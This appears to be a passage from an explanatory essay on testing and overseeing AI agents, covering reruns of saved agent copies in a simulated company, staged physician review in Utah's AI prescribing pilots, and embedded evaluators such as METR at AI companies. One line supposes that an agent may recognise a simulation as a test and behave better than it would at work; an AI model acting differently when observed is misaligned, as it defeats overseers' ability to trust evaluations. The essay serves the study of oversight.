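AI agents remove some of these obstacles. A developer can start identical copies of an agent from the same saved point, change one thing at a time and log everything each copy does. A restored copy also retains nothing from earlier trials except what the testers leave in its notes, whereas the managers at Essex remembered their first team when they met their second.

Imagine a simulated software company with $900,000 in cash on day 200. A large customer offers a three-year contract that would require $400,000 of new servers. With invented results, a test of this one decision could go as follows:

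1. The testers save the state of the company and the agent's notes at the moment the offer arrives.
2. They start 100 copies of the agent from that point, and 40 accept the contract.
3. They start another 100 copies with one extra sentence, which mentions that the company has already spent $50,000 on negotiations. That money is gone whatever the agent decides, but 70 copies now accept.
4. The testers run the company forward through 100 different simulated markets, once with the contract and once without. The same rule-based program manages the company each time.

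The rise from 40 to 70 acceptances is about 4.5 times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. It would show that an irrelevant fact sways the agent, and the testers might learn how from the logs. Step 4 tests whether accepting the contract was a good idea. Accepting might raise average final cash by $300,000 but also raise bankruptcies from 2 in 100 runs to 9. The testers could then call the decision reckless even if the contract paid off in the agent's own run. Nobody can test HP's purchase of Autonomy this way, because nobody can observe how HP would have done without it.

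Using the same markets for both choices also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose final cash varies between markets with a standard deviation of $1 million, and the results with and without the contract correlate at 0.9. With 100 markets, the standard error of the average difference is about $45,000. With a separate set of 100 markets for each choice, it would be about $141,000, and reducing it to $45,000 would take ten times as many runs.

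Choosing who manages the company afterwards is harder. A contract that would ruin the company under a simple program might work under an agent skilled enough to handle the customer, so the testers should probably try step 4 with each of them in charge.

### What reruns leave unknown

Copies of an agent share its faults. If the agent doesn't understand a penalty clause, all 100 copies may misjudge the contract in the same way, and their agreement will look like sound judgement. A thousand runs without a failure would put the failure rate below 0.3% by the 3/n rule, but only for this decision in this company.

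When a developer replaces the model, testers can give the saved decisions to the new one. They can also rerun real decisions by restoring the emails and accounts an agent had at the time and asking a new copy to decide again. But the company can't reset its customers and competitors, so the testers have to trust the simulator's prediction of what a different choice would have led to.

The agent may also recognise the simulation as a test and behave better than it would at work.

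A company can divide some real markets even though it can't reset them. A chain with 300 shops could let one model set prices in 150 randomly chosen shops and another model set them in the rest. This is close to the Essex design, but it uses real customers, so the results wouldn't depend on how realistic a simulator is. It would work for prices and stock, but not for decisions about the whole chain, such as whether to sell it.

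### Prescribing in stages

Employers often give a new manager small decisions before large ones. This limits the damage from mistakes and produces a record of real work that the employer can examine. Utah is trying a formal version of this with AI. In a pilot that runs until October 2027, a system from Nolla Health prescribes acne creams and gels to adults. It can choose only from preapproved treatments and doesn't handle severe acne.

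ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* both describe three stages, but with different details:

| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves every prescription in advance, for 100 patients | Two physicians approve every prescription in advance |
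| 2 | Physicians review prescriptions daily after the AI issues them, for 500 patients | Physicians review prescriptions weekly after the AI issues them |
| 3 | Physicians review a sample weekly | Physicians review at least 10% monthly |

In the state's account, progress also depends on results. Before the system can leave the first stage, physicians must agree with at least 95% of its decisions over hundreds of cases. The system must also never miss a *hard stop*, a condition such as pregnancy that requires it to refuse or call in a person. A fixed number of patients would be a poor substitute, because a system could reach that number while performing badly.

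The first stage should catch common errors. A mistake the AI makes with one patient in 20 has a 99% chance of appearing among the first 100 patients. A mistake that affects one patient in 1,000 has only a 10% chance of appearing there and a 39% chance among the 500 in the second stage. By the third stage, reviewers miss most individual errors. If five patients get the wrong treatment, reviewers who check a random 10% of prescriptions have a 41% chance of seeing at least one of the five.

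Patients will report some of the rest. The state requires physicians to review every reported adverse event, and after a severe one, the system goes back to full review in advance. The failures most likely to go undetected are therefore rare ones that patients don't notice.

Reviewers can also miss the same things as the AI. A physician who sees the same photographs and answers as the AI will probably approve the same cream for a patient who forgot to mention an allergy. The American College of Physicians raised a related concern about an earlier Utah pilot in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. A refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient's condition is getting worse. A reviewer who checks only whether the refill follows the rules might miss that and record the AI's decision as correct.

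### What physicians' agreement measures

High agreement can be easy to achieve when most cases are alike. If a standard cream is right for 96 patients in 100, an AI that gives it to everyone will pass a test that requires 95% agreement while getting every exception wrong. The rule about hard stops prevents this only for exceptions that someone thought to list.

Early results from the Doctronic pilot show how much an approval rate depends on how it is counted. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company's physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended. A second physician reviewed cases in which the first had asked for more information, which brought the share approved by at least one physician to 97%. This second review could only raise the rate, because it excluded the renewals that the first physician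 had approved. If two physicians each independently approved 91% of renewals, 99% would have at least one approval but only 83% would have both.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that physicians agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with one another. That is encouraging, but it complicates the use of a fixed threshold. A third pilot, run by Legion Health, renews psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement on the pilot's first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. If physicians honestly disagreed about psychiatric renewals as often as they did about Doctronic's cases, even an excellent system would fail unless its reviewers were unusually lenient. Legion's cases may be simpler, since the pilot covers fewer drugs.

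The state has addressed a weakness in counting cases. Originally, Doctronic could move to its second stage after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medicines needs its own 250, so a long run of successful asthma renewals no longer counts as evidence about drugs for high blood pressure.

When Nolla's authority grows, the AI gets more freedom to make the same kind of decision, whereas a promoted manager usually has to make new kinds. A hundred well-judged purchases of $10,000 are only weak evidence about how someone would handle a $1 billion acquisition. Reviewing decisions afterward is also less useful for executives. A physician who disagrees with a prescription the next morning can stop the treatment, but a board can't easily undo an acquisition and may not know for years that it was a mistake.

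Random sampling would transfer better. If an agent can't tell which of its decisions someone will check, the sample should reflect its typical performance more closely than a scheduled review does. A company could randomly check an executive-level agent's many smaller decisions and keep advance approval for the few irreversible ones.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

A board or a state regulator can demand the records of an agent it supervises. Other outsiders usually depend on what the developer publishes. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information relevant to safety is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so the company has begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has company equipment and space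 in Anthropic's offices. METR will publish its findings, but Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive ones.

The earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but redacted nothing. METR had far better access for its November assessment, which Anthropic redacted heavily. METR's judgement was better informed as a result, but the redactions made it harder for readers to check.

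In November 2026, OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. When developers replace models about every two months, even a short delay could mean that a report describes a model most customers have stopped using.

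Under Anthropic's criteria for independence, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. That removes one conflict of interest, though an evaluator may still hesitate to annoy a company that controls its future access. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, argues that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

Evaluators inside a company could use their access to build repeatable tests. They could draw 300 decisions at random from the logs of agents' real work, have several experts judge them without knowing how they turned out, and give each new model the same decisions to make. They could then publish how many serious mistakes the old model made and how many of those the new one repeated. Competitors could learn very little from these counts about how the company trains its models, so the company would have less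 reason to redact them.
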